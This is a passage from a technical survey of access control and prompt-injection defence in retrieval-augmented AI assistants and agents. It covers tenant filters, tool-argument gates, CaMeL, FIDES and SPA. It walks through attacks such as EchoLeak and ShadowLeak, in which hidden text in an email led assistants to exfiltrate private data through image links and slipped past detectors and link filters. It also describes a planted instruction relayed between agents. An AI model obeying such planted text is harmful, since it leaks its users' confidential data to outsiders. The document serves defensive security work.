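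The second row gives the strongest reason to prefer the database. Baig and colleagues' production system still uses the application module because they did not yet have approval for the changes the database version needs. They tested the database version on a local copy.

PostgreSQL and SQL Server have this protection built in as row-level security, which adds a condition to every query on a table. *Relevance Is Not Permission* (Kumar, 2026) gives a working example for a PostgreSQL table of chunks. Trusted code, not the model, sets the tenant and the user's roles at the start of each transaction. The database then returns only rows with that tenant and at least one matching role. The condition applies to vector searches as well as other queries, whether a developer or a model wrote them.

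A table's owner can bypass the policy unless the developer forces it to apply, and database superusers can always bypass it. If an agent connects with an administrator's account, the policy would appear to be in place but would not restrict the agent's access.

The database also needs a trustworthy value for the current tenant. In Kumar's example, any session can change the setting that holds it. If the model could send its own SQL, it could set the tenant to firm B and then run a query that the policy would allow. MySQL's session variables have the same weakness, so the MySQL views do not fully restrict a model that can send its own SQL. Kumar recommends limiting the model to a fixed search function, or having the database check the identity against a signed session token.

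Reused database connections are another risk. Applications often keep connections open and pass them from one request to the next. If Ben's scope stayed attached to a connection that Ana's request then used, her search would cover both firms even if the SQL were correct. Kumar's example avoids this by making the setting expire at the end of each transaction. Baig and colleagues open a new connection for every request, which took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. They measured this over a private network link, so the delay would be shorter if the server and database were close together. They now consider it better to reuse connections and reset the scope each time, though a missed reset could expose another tenant's data.

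### Joins and graph links

A filter can cover the table that an SQL query starts from but miss the tables combined with it through a join. In the hotel system, a booking can refer to a guest record in a shared register, and another hotel may have created that record. A query that limits the bookings to one hotel but joins the guest records without also filtering them by hotel can return another hotel's data.

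Baig and colleagues examined the links between tables in their production database and found that about two-fifths crossed a tenant boundary at least once. In the worst case, 15.72% of a link's rows crossed, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a phone number. Another link from the same table crossed in only about 0.0014% of rows, a difference that a developer could not have guessed from the table names. These figures describe what a careless join would expose; the researchers never ran such a join on the production system.

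Their builder handles this by having a tool's author declare each join as an object that names the table to join. The builder rejects tables that are not on its list and adds the tenant condition to the tables it allows. It also records the joined table in the audit log, which previously named only the main table and so would not have revealed a leak through a join.

Graph-based RAG systems have a similar problem. They store links between documents, people and organisations, and follow those links to find related material. Suppose the leave policy in chunk 2 and the merger plan in chunk 5 both name Ben as an adviser. Ana's search correctly finds chunk 2, but if the program then follows the link from Ben to other documents without checking her rights, it reaches the merger plan.

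Xu and colleagues describe a defence called Retrieval Pivot, which checks authorisation at each hop, meaning each step from one item to the next. If N(d) is the set of items linked to d, the program continues only to

N(d) ∩ E(u)

In Ana's case, a program that checks permissions at each hop would stop before chunk 5, the merger plan. A check on the final results alone would also remove the plan, but the plan could still affect the answer. If it mentioned the supplier, the program could pass through it to the supplier's letter in chunk 6. Ana may read the letter, so it would pass the final check, even though it would be in her results only because of a confidential document.

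### When the model has to choose a value

Removing the tenant argument is not always practical. Ben may need to compare the two firms' leave policies, and other tools need values such as a customer number or an amount of money. In these cases, code can check each value the model supplies against a policy the model can't change.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether common agent software does this by default. The audit covered the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the toolkit that lets agents use the payment company Stripe. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent has. None checked by default, before every tool call, whether the user was authorised to use the particular values in that call.

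LangChain, for example, looks up the tool the model named, generally checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. For a search tool, `tenant = "B"` passes this check because it is text. LlamaIndex works similarly. Stripe's toolkit can limit the types of action, and a restricted key limits them further, but within those limits the toolkit passes on the customer and amount the model chose.

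These findings concern default behavior and do not show that every application is vulnerable. A developer can add a check or ask a person to approve each call, and a search tool may verify the user's rights itself. The audit did not cover any checks Stripe might make on its own servers.

Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and its tools. It allows a call only if

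tool ∈ P and value(k) ∈ A(k) for every restricted argument k

P is the list of permitted tools, and A(k) is the list of permitted values for argument k. ScopeGate also limits payment amounts and can require a unique key for each action, so that a repeated call does not make the same payment twice. It blocks any call that fails a check or causes an error.

In Ben's session on firm A, the list for `tenant` would contain only "A". If the supplier's letter led the agent to request firm B's files, ScopeGate would refuse the call. If Ben started a session to compare the firms, the list would contain both names. If every session's list instead contained all the firms Ben is entitled to access, the letter could again lead the agent to retrieve firm B's files during his session on firm A.

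The lists must not come from a model at any stage. If a model read Ben's emails and decided which firms the session should cover, text in an email could change the policy before the agent made its first call. Mellafe Zuvic rules out using model output even when an operator prepares the policy in advance, and requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation.

In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain's default code carried out a call that sent a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate refused the same call because the account was not on its list. The other tests gave these results:

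| Test | Calls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attempts to get past the checks | 48 | refused all 48 |
| Unauthorised calls from an attacking model that saw the reasons for refusal | 29 | refused all 29 |
| Payment agent using Latam-GPT | 10 | refused all 10 |
| Legitimate calls | 10 | allowed all 10 |

The same person designed the control and its tests, and the attacking model had only 40 attempts, nine of which were malformed. For a fixed list, though, the code is better evidence that the control works than the number of refusals, because a more persuasive prompt doesn't change whether an account is on the list.

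Code that enforces permissions must still be correct. An early version of ScopeGate let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"). It checked whether the amount was above the limit, which is always false for NaN. The corrected version requires a finite number within the permitted range.

Ten legitimate calls are also too few to judge convenience. A control that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow ten in a row about 11% of the time. Most wrong refusals would probably come from outdated lists, for instance if Ben took on a third client and nobody added the firm.

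### Injection tests with and without a filter

Arceo and Narsing tested a server that takes the user's tenant from a login token and applies the access filter outside the model. They used the store described earlier, which holds 300 synthetic documents from three tenants. Besides the ordinary searches for another tenant's material, they sent 90 prompts containing injections. In each, they told the system to override its instructions, impersonated a privileged role, claimed to be debugging the system or tried to manipulate its context.

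The prompts ran in four configurations, which varied whether the user's own program (the client) or the server controlled the agent's steps, and whether the search had an access filter. A result counted as a leak if the search returned another tenant's data.

| Program in control | Leaks without a filter | Leaks with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 72 of 90 (80%) | 0 of 90 |
| Server | 56 of 90 (62%) | 0 of 90 |

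The unfiltered systems had no access control for an injection to defeat, so their leaks are not evidence that injection worked. Arceo and Narsing attribute these leaks to normal relevance search, which returned other tenants' documents because they matched the words in the prompt. Without a filter, ordinary searches containing no injection leaked even more often, at 98 to 100%. An attacker therefore didn't need injections, though the higher rate doesn't show that injections reduce leaks, because the two sets of prompts were worded differently.

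The test therefore indicates that a shared store needs an access filter, and that these 90 injections did not affect a filter that takes nothing from the prompt. It provides no evidence about filters written by a model, because none of the four configurations had one. Based only on 90 trials without a leak, the true leak rate could still be about 3%. The design is stronger evidence against leaks, because it gives the model no way to change the tenant.

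The filter worked equally well whether the client or the server controlled the agent's steps, as long as the client used the filtered search. A user who modified the client could call an unfiltered one. Arceo and Narsing therefore have the server run the tools and check permissions, while the client can still decide how to compose the agent and handle steps where speed matters. In their tests, putting the server in control of the agent's steps added about three seconds to each answer, and client-controlled systems handled roughly twice as many requests under heavy load. An application that only needs to restrict document access could avoid some of this slowdown by filtering every search the client can reach. The client could then control the agent's steps but could not skip the check.

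Checking the login, evaluating the policy and finding the right store added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. On a local GPU server, the metadata filter alone added 5.5 milliseconds.

### Why late filtering loses results

A late filter can keep data secret and still make the search much worse. Suppose a third firm, C, joins the application and adds its own leave policy as chunk 7. Ana asks for the two best matches to "leave policy", and the similarity scores are:

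| Rank | Chunk | Score | May Ana read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, firm B's policy | 0.91 | no |
| 2 | 7, firm C's policy | 0.90 | no |
| 3 | 2, firm A's 2026 policy | 0.89 | yes |
| 4 | 1, firm A's 2025 policy | 0.86 | yes |

With post-filtering, the search selects chunks 4 and 7, the filter removes both, and Ana gets nothing. With pre-filtering, the search considers only documents that Ana may read and returns chunks 2 and 1. Both methods protect the other firms' policies, but only pre-filtering finds her own firm's.

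An application can compensate by fetching more candidates than it needs. Four would be enough here. If the user may read a share p of the documents near the question, the search needs roughly k / p candidates to end up with k results. A firm that owns 1% of similar documents would need about 500 candidates for five results. If the search fetched only 25 and the firm's documents were spread evenly, about 78% of its searches would return nothing.

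Arceo and Narsing measured recall at 5, the share of the relevant chunks that appear in the first five results. They used sqlite-vec, a small database extension that can't apply the filter during the search, and fetched five times as many candidates as they needed:

| Chunks in the store | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

The application would seem fine in a small trial and then fail almost completely as the store grew, without leaking anything or reporting an error. But each figure is exactly 100 divided by the number of chunks, probably because of how the synthetic test was built. Recall may not fall so quickly in a real store. If firm A's share of the similar documents stayed at one-third, 25 candidates would include about eight of its chunks whether the store held 300 chunks or 50,000. The loss becomes serious when new customers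 reduce each firm's share.

Row-level security does not necessarily solve this, because the database enforcing the condition may still apply it after the search. Kumar points out that pgvector, PostgreSQL's extension for vector search, by default collects candidates from its approximate index before applying the security policy. A request for ten chunks can then return one or none. Arceo and Narsing recommend pgvector as a database that can filter during the search, but a developer who followed this advice without checking the settings could still lose results.

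Since version 0.8.0, pgvector has had an option to continue searching until enough rows pass the filter. The search still stops after examining a set number of rows, 20,000 by default, so a tenant with a tiny share of a very large store may get too few results. Developers should test with their smallest tenant, since the problem may never affect the largest.

### Separate and access-aware indexes

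Another solution is to give each group of readers its own index. Ana's search would then cover only chunks 1, 2 and 6, with no forbidden documents to remove. The server has to choose the index from her token, because letting the model choose it would give the model the same power as letting it choose the tenant.

The drawback is that the same chunks are stored in several indexes. Suppose the original store has five roles: staff and managers at each firm, and an adviser with Ben's rights. If managers may also read staff documents, the five indexes hold 3, 4, 1, 2 and 6 chunks. That makes 16 stored copies of six chunks, and when a document changes, the application has to update every copy of it.

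Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, look for a compromise. Their method first groups documents that have exactly the same readers into blocks. The example store has four blocks: {1, 2, 6}, {3}, {4} and {5}. Ana's search needs only the first block, Ben's needs all four, and the application stores each chunk once.

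Searching many small blocks can be slow, so the method adjusts them within a storage limit. It can copy a block into another index whose readers all have the right to see it, which uses more space but keeps forbidden documents out of their searches. It can also merge two blocks, which saves space but creates a mixed index. For a user with role r, Han and colleagues measure the extra work in a mixed index by

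λ = ⌈ number of chunks in the index / number that r may read ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. If Ana searched one index of all six chunks, λ would be 6 / 3 = 2, and the search would examine about twice as many candidates. The program searches the unmixed indexes first, then uses the results to decide whether a longer search of a mixed index could find anything better. Mixed indexes still need an access filter, and a fault in that filter could disclose data.

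In tests on three datasets, with each query using one role, the more thorough version of the method searched 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee, two earlier systems. A simpler version searched nearly as fast and took two to four seconds to divide up a million vectors, while the thorough version took 77 to 1,339 seconds.

The method suits companies with a small, fairly stable set of roles. It is less useful if every document has its own list of readers, because there would be nearly as many blocks as documents. Han and colleagues also found that a single index with post-filtering is more efficient for users who may read most of the collection. The special indexes might help Ana a lot but would do little for Ben.

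| Method | Chunks that Ana's search may examine | Stored copies | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-filtering | all six | 6 | may return too few results |
| Pre-filtering | 1, 2 and 6 | 6 | needs a database that can search efficiently with a filter |
| Row-level security with pgvector's default search | all six | 6 | may return too few results |
| One index per role | 1, 2 and 6 | 16 | more storage and more copies to update |
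| Access-aware indexes | 1, 2 and 6, plus others in mixed indexes | 6 or more, up to a set limit | has to adapt when roles change |

### Users with several tenants

Ana's filter compares the tenant column with one value, so a database with an index on that column can go straight to firm A's rows. Ben's filter has to compare it with a set, {"A", "B"}, and the way that condition is written can greatly affect speed.

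Baig and colleagues measured this on the largest indexed table in use in their hotel database, with an artificial scope of three tenants. One version stored the set as a list and used a function to check whether each row's tenant was on it. Because the column was inside a function, the database could not use the index to jump to the right rows and scanned the whole index instead. The typical query took 5,781 milliseconds.

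Another version turned the list into a small temporary table and joined it to the data. The database could then look up each of the three tenants directly, and the query took 101 milliseconds. The first version was 57 times slower, although both returned the same rows. This ratio compares two ways of writing the same access condition, not a query with the condition and one without it. The query took 81 milliseconds with the three tenants written directly into it, but application code then has to write the scope into each query, which enforcement in the database is meant to avoid.

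The faster version works only if the tenant column has an index, and about a fifth of the tables checked lacked one. The production system also slowed for users with many tenants. A query that took about one second with 10 tenants took 10 seconds with 15, because the database switched to a different index. With 20 tenants, the version enforced by the database took 1.5 seconds and the application module took 10.1.

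Most of the module's extra time came from excluding deleted records, not from checking tenants. Baig and colleagues think a combined index on tenant and deletion date would remove much of the delay, but they could not test this because their copy of the database was read-only.

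## What correct permissions do not prevent

A fully correct access filter can still leave firm B's merger plan at risk, because Ben is allowed to read the plan. Suppose Ben's session covers both firms and he asks the assistant to answer the supplier's letter. Hidden text in the letter claims that a complete reply must mention any planned change of ownership.

| Assistant's action | Check | Result |
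|---|---|---|
| fetches the letter in chunk 6 | may Ben read chunk 6? | yes |
| searches for plans of a merger and finds chunk 5 | may Ben read chunk 5? | yes |
| puts the plan in the reply and sends it | may Ben email the supplier? | yes |

All three results are correct, yet the supplier, who has no account on the system, now has the merger plan. Nobody broke an access rule, but the assistant acted as a confused deputy by using Ben's authority on the supplier's behalf.

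The letter first steers the search to bring chunk 5 into the prompt, then gets the chunk's contents out. Blocking either step would have stopped this disclosure. But an attacker doesn't always need to steer the search. If Ben had asked how the merger would affect the supplier's contract, chunk 5 would have been in the prompt anyway, and only blocking the second step would have helped. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

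### Cases in Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows all three. Copilot answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Copilot had access to the emails and files that the employee using it could read. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could still obtain this material by sending the employee one email.

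In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) gives the account of the researchers who found the vulnerability. The email could have no effect unless Copilot retrieved it, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on common office topics, including leave. This made it likely that some part would match whatever the employee asked. Once the text was in the prompt, it got the model to take the most sensitive information it could find there and put it into the web address of an image. The employee's program then loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

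The attack got past three safeguards. Microsoft's injection detector missed the email because the email seemed to address a human reader and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed external links from its answers, except those in one less common format. The web page loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from any other site.

According to Ravia, the email could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved for the employee's own question, so it didn't need to influence the search. Even a filter that exactly matched the employee's access rights would not have prevented this.

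Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, a month before the public disclosure. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot began to strip such links and images from incoming external content, which makes it harder to get data out. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages, and any hostile text in them, out of Copilot's context in some situations. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

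In two similar cases, the hostile email did steer the search. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail.

| Case | What the email influenced | How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2024 | a search of the user's inbox, and the answer | a link containing invisible data, which the user had to click | July 2024 |
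| EchoLeak, 2025 | the answer | an image that loaded automatically | May 2025 |
| ShadowLeak, 2025 | a search of the user's inbox, and the agent's browsing | a web page that the agent visited | August 2025 |

In each case the assistant read only what its user could read. ShadowLeak was also hard for a company to notice, because the request came from the research agent's servers and might not appear in the user's browser or the company's monitoring. Researchers showed that the route worked in all three cases, but their demonstrations are not evidence that criminals used it.

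A similar attack can aim to mislead the user rather than steal data. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) considers an untrusted employee who tries to corrupt the answers Copilot gives colleagues. Because they trust Copilot, they may accept a claim from it that they would question from the employee. No data has to leave the company, so controls on outgoing links and emails wouldn't help.

### Limiting retrieval to the task

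If Ben is answering the letter for firm A, code can restrict the session to that firm so that the letter can no longer make the assistant fetch the merger plan. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) compares this to a payment, where a user who asks an agent to pay $100 has not authorised it to pay $499, even if the agent's spending limit is $500.

As with ScopeGate's lists, the limit has to come from a source the letter can't influence. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses a list of permitted actions and resources that people have reviewed for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes computing permissions when the agent receives its task, from the user's role, the organisation's policy and the task itself. It argues that this is practical for software agents, whose tasks arrive as text, although it never was for human staff. But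 the OverAct tests showed that a user's request is often too vague to define what the task needs.

A task limit also protects only the chunks it excludes. In the session for firm A, the letter could still cause the assistant to send the pay review in chunk 3 to the supplier. If Ben asks how the merger affects the supplier's contract, the assistant needs both chunk 5 and chunk 6 to answer, so no limit on retrieval can separate the secret from the hostile text.

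Keeping hostile documents out of the prompt would solve that problem, but it requires recognising them. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a filter that scores each search result for signs of manipulation and replaces suspicious results with the next ones in the ranking. Across three search methods, it reduced the share of cases with a planted page in the top ten from 85–94% to 14–16%, and withheld about 0.6% of harmless results. The planted pages were of the same types as those used to train the filter, and were not adapted to evade it. In a follow-up with two small models, the researchers confirmed no successful attacks even without the filter, so they could not measure whether it prevented any.

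### Fixing the plan before reading documents

An agent can also resist steering by planning every step before it reads any documents, as in Girrens and Wang's SPA. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. Ordinary code runs the program and passes values between the steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) traces the two-model design to earlier work by Willison.

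For Ben's request, the program might be:

1. Fetch the supplier's letter.
2. Have the quarantined model draft a reply to it.
3. Send the draft to the supplier's address on file.

The letter can spoil the draft, but it can't add a search for the merger plan. If the program contains a condition, such as "if the letter mentions a delay, fetch the delivery schedule", the letter can affect which branch runs but can't create a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL against a known attack in which public data makes a database agent query a private database, much as the letter made Ben's assistant search for chunk 5. The attack failed every time, but the researchers ran only five trials.

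As with SPA, a document can still supply a value that the fixed plan uses. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to look up the information requested in the letter and then reply. The program has to extract a topic from the letter and search for it. If the letter gives "merger" as the topic, each step runs as planned and chunk 5 still ends up in the reply.

CaMeL's second protection deals with this. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a rule written in code checks these records and allows or refuses the call. The draft now contains text from chunk 5, which the supplier may not read, so a suitable rule would stop the email.

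CaMeLoT, an extension to CaMeL, checks some rules on the whole program before any tool runs. One such rule is that the recipient of a message must never come from an untrusted source. Checking first avoids running part of a plan that is bound to fail, and the planner can use the reason for the failure to repair the plan. The method has to simplify loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave a main agent, a database agent and a messaging agent each their own copy of CaMeL, without rules on data. They asked the main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database. The instruction did not change the main agent's or the database agent's plan. But the main agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request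 as coming from a trusted user. The messaging agent's plan therefore included emailing the applicants' details to an outside address.

Their remedy sends instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% rate shows that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap between agents, so it is little evidence of how often an attack aimed at that gap, like the one in the applicant example, would succeed.

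### Labels that restrict where data may go

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, relies more heavily on labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether an outsider could have written it, and a confidentiality label, which lists its permitted readers. As with the combined summaries described earlier, a text carries the restrictions of every document it draws on:

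readers(text) = ⋂ readers(d), over all documents d used in the text

One rule allows a message only if every recipient is in this set. For replies to the supplier, it gives:

| Chunks used in the reply | Permitted readers | May the assistant send it to the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | the supplier, firm A's staff, Ben | yes |
| 5 and 6 | Ben | no |
| 2 and 6 | firm A's staff, Ben | no |

The control in the second row stops the attack, however persuasive the hidden text is and however the model words the plan. The drawback, shown in the third row, is that someone would have to approve legitimate exceptions. For example, Ben might have a good reason to give the supplier a date from firm A's leave policy, such as arranging a delivery.

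A second rule, for integrity, lets the assistant take a consequential action, such as sending an email or making a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. In a simple agent, one outside document blocks every such action for the rest of the conversation. FIDES avoids much of this blocking by storing untrusted results as variables. The planning model receives a name such as `letter_1` instead of the text, and can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

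Some tasks can't proceed until the planner learns something from the document. FIDES lets a quarantined model answer only in a restricted form, such as yes or no or one item from a list. For Ben, the list of topics might be "delivery", "invoice" and "returns". The letter could make the model choose the wrong topic, but the model couldn't choose "merger", which isn't on the list. A developer can decide how much of this influence to accept. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their evaluation because most tasks in the benchmark did not need it.

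FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted instructions. A basic agent without rules carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks, and FIDES without its rules carried out 21. With the rules on, neither carried out any. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark had scored as successful attacks but a manual review removed. Some of those cases were false text in an answer or messages that the rules permitted. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, but a document could still distort what the user read.

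Labels also miss information that an outsider can infer from the assistant's behaviour. Suppose the assistant emails the supplier only if the merger plan includes a new warehouse. Even if the email contains nothing from chunk 5, its arrival reveals that the plan includes the warehouse. FIDES does not track this kind of leak, because that would require blocking most outgoing actions after the agent had read anything confidential.

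CaMeL tries to track which variables depend on secrets, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in its tracking. If a program changes a variable only when a secret condition is true, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. Otherwise the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that it doesn't track. Whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs of its tracking. Their agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

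*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that focuses on preventing leaks when an agent sends a message. FlowSeal tracks which sensitive records the agent has read and checks the recipient of each outgoing message. If it is unclear whether the recipient is trusted, a checker compares the message with those records, looking for copied text, paraphrases and coded references. The checker returns only "safe" or "blocked", since an explanation might reveal something about the records.

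### The cost in completed tasks

SPA combines a fixed plan with labels. The table shows how many harmless tasks agents completed on AgentDojo. The last row is for the version of AgentDojo with linked queries. The FIDES figures are averages over the four task types.

| System | Successful attacks with rules on | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with the FIDES rules | 0 | 84% | 42% |
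| FIDES | 0 | 61% | 50% |
| SPA, single queries | 0 | 53% | 29% |
| SPA, linked queries | 0.2% | 63% | 35% |

The FIDES tests used GPT-4o and the SPA tests GPT-5.4-nano, so the rows do not show which system is better. Within each row, the rules make the agent much less useful. The basic agent with rules was just as secure as FIDES in this test, so the hidden variables mainly improve usefulness, from 42% to 50%.

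Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its rules turned on. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a rerun of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw completed 59. The rerun connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have caused some of its failures.

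In SPA, the fixed plan provided nearly all the measured security. Without the label rules, only four of 949 attacks succeeded. The rules Girrens and Wang added stopped those four but rejected about half of all plans, a small measured gain for so many rejections. However, the benchmark is a weak test of the rules, which are meant to catch false values, because its attacks mainly plant instructions, which a fixed plan already resists.

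Better models reduce some of the performance loss. With o1, a reasoning model from 2024, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with hidden variables. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that their separate channels reduced performance less as models became more capable. But no model can complete a task that the rules forbid. By Costa and colleagues' classification, the right steps depend on the documents' contents in over 40% of the banking and chat tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks. An application that mostly summarises documents would therefore lose much less functionality than one that follows instructions in incoming files.

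For a document assistant, the rule on recipients is probably the best trade-off between security and usefulness. It restricts only outgoing data, so Ben could still ask any question and read the answer. For this to work, the application must treat every channel through which data can leave as a message with recipients, including links and images in an answer, since that is how the data left in EchoLeak. A strict integrity rule is easier to justify for an agent that makes payments or deletes files.

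These controls do not replace permissions. Surapani and colleagues argue that at every tool call the application needs a record of who gave the agent its authority and a separate record of where its information came from. The application uses the first to keep Ana from reading the merger plan, and the second to stop instructions in the supplier's letter from exploiting Ben's right to read that plan.

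### Caches and conversation memory

A cached answer can bypass the access filter even if users don't share a cache. Suppose Ben stops advising firm B on Friday. On Monday, the filter correctly excludes chunks 4 and 5, but his question about the merger matches one he asked last week, and the cache returns the old answer. A separate cache for each user would keep Ben's answers from Ana, but Ben could still receive answers he is no longer allowed to see.

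The application can prevent both by storing the list of chunks behind each answer and reusing the answer for user u only if

sources(answer) ⊆ E(u) ∩ T

where E(u) is the user's entitlement now, not when the application saved the answer, and T is the present task scope. Ben could reuse Ana's answer about the 2026 leave policy, which came from chunk 2. Ana could not reuse Ben's comparison of the two firms' policies, which came from chunks 2 and 4. The list must contain every chunk that was in the prompt, because the model may have used one without citing it. This makes reuse less frequent, since one forbidden chunk rules out the whole answer even if it contributed nothing.

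Conversation history has the same weakness. If Ben compares the firms' documents and then switches the session to firm A, new searches will exclude chunk 5, but its text may still be in the conversation. The supplier's letter could then cause the plan to leak without any search, just as EchoLeak could expose the chat history. When the task scope changes, the application should therefore start a new conversation or remove earlier text outside the new scope.

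Saved memories can also bring back hostile text, as in the invoice attack described earlier. SPA guards against such delayed attacks by splitting each saved result into a value, its label and a short description. The planning model receives only the description. When a later plan uses the value, the original label comes with it, so text from the supplier's letter is still treated as untrusted a week later.

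The planner could usually find what it needed from the descriptions. When the earlier result existed, later plans retrieved it in 95% of cases without the label rules and 90% with them. Letting the planner read the stored values raised the task completion rate from 63% to 66% and the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.6%. Girrens and Wang warn that their test only weakly represents delayed attacks, so the small increase is poor evidence that letting the planner read stored values is safe.

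SPA restores the label that a value had when the system stored it, so the label can be out of date, just like permissions copied into an index. The application can avoid this by saving the chunk's identifier with each summary and looking up the chunk's current permissions whenever it uses the summary. If someone has deleted the chunk, the lookup will find no permissions, and the application should withhold the summary.
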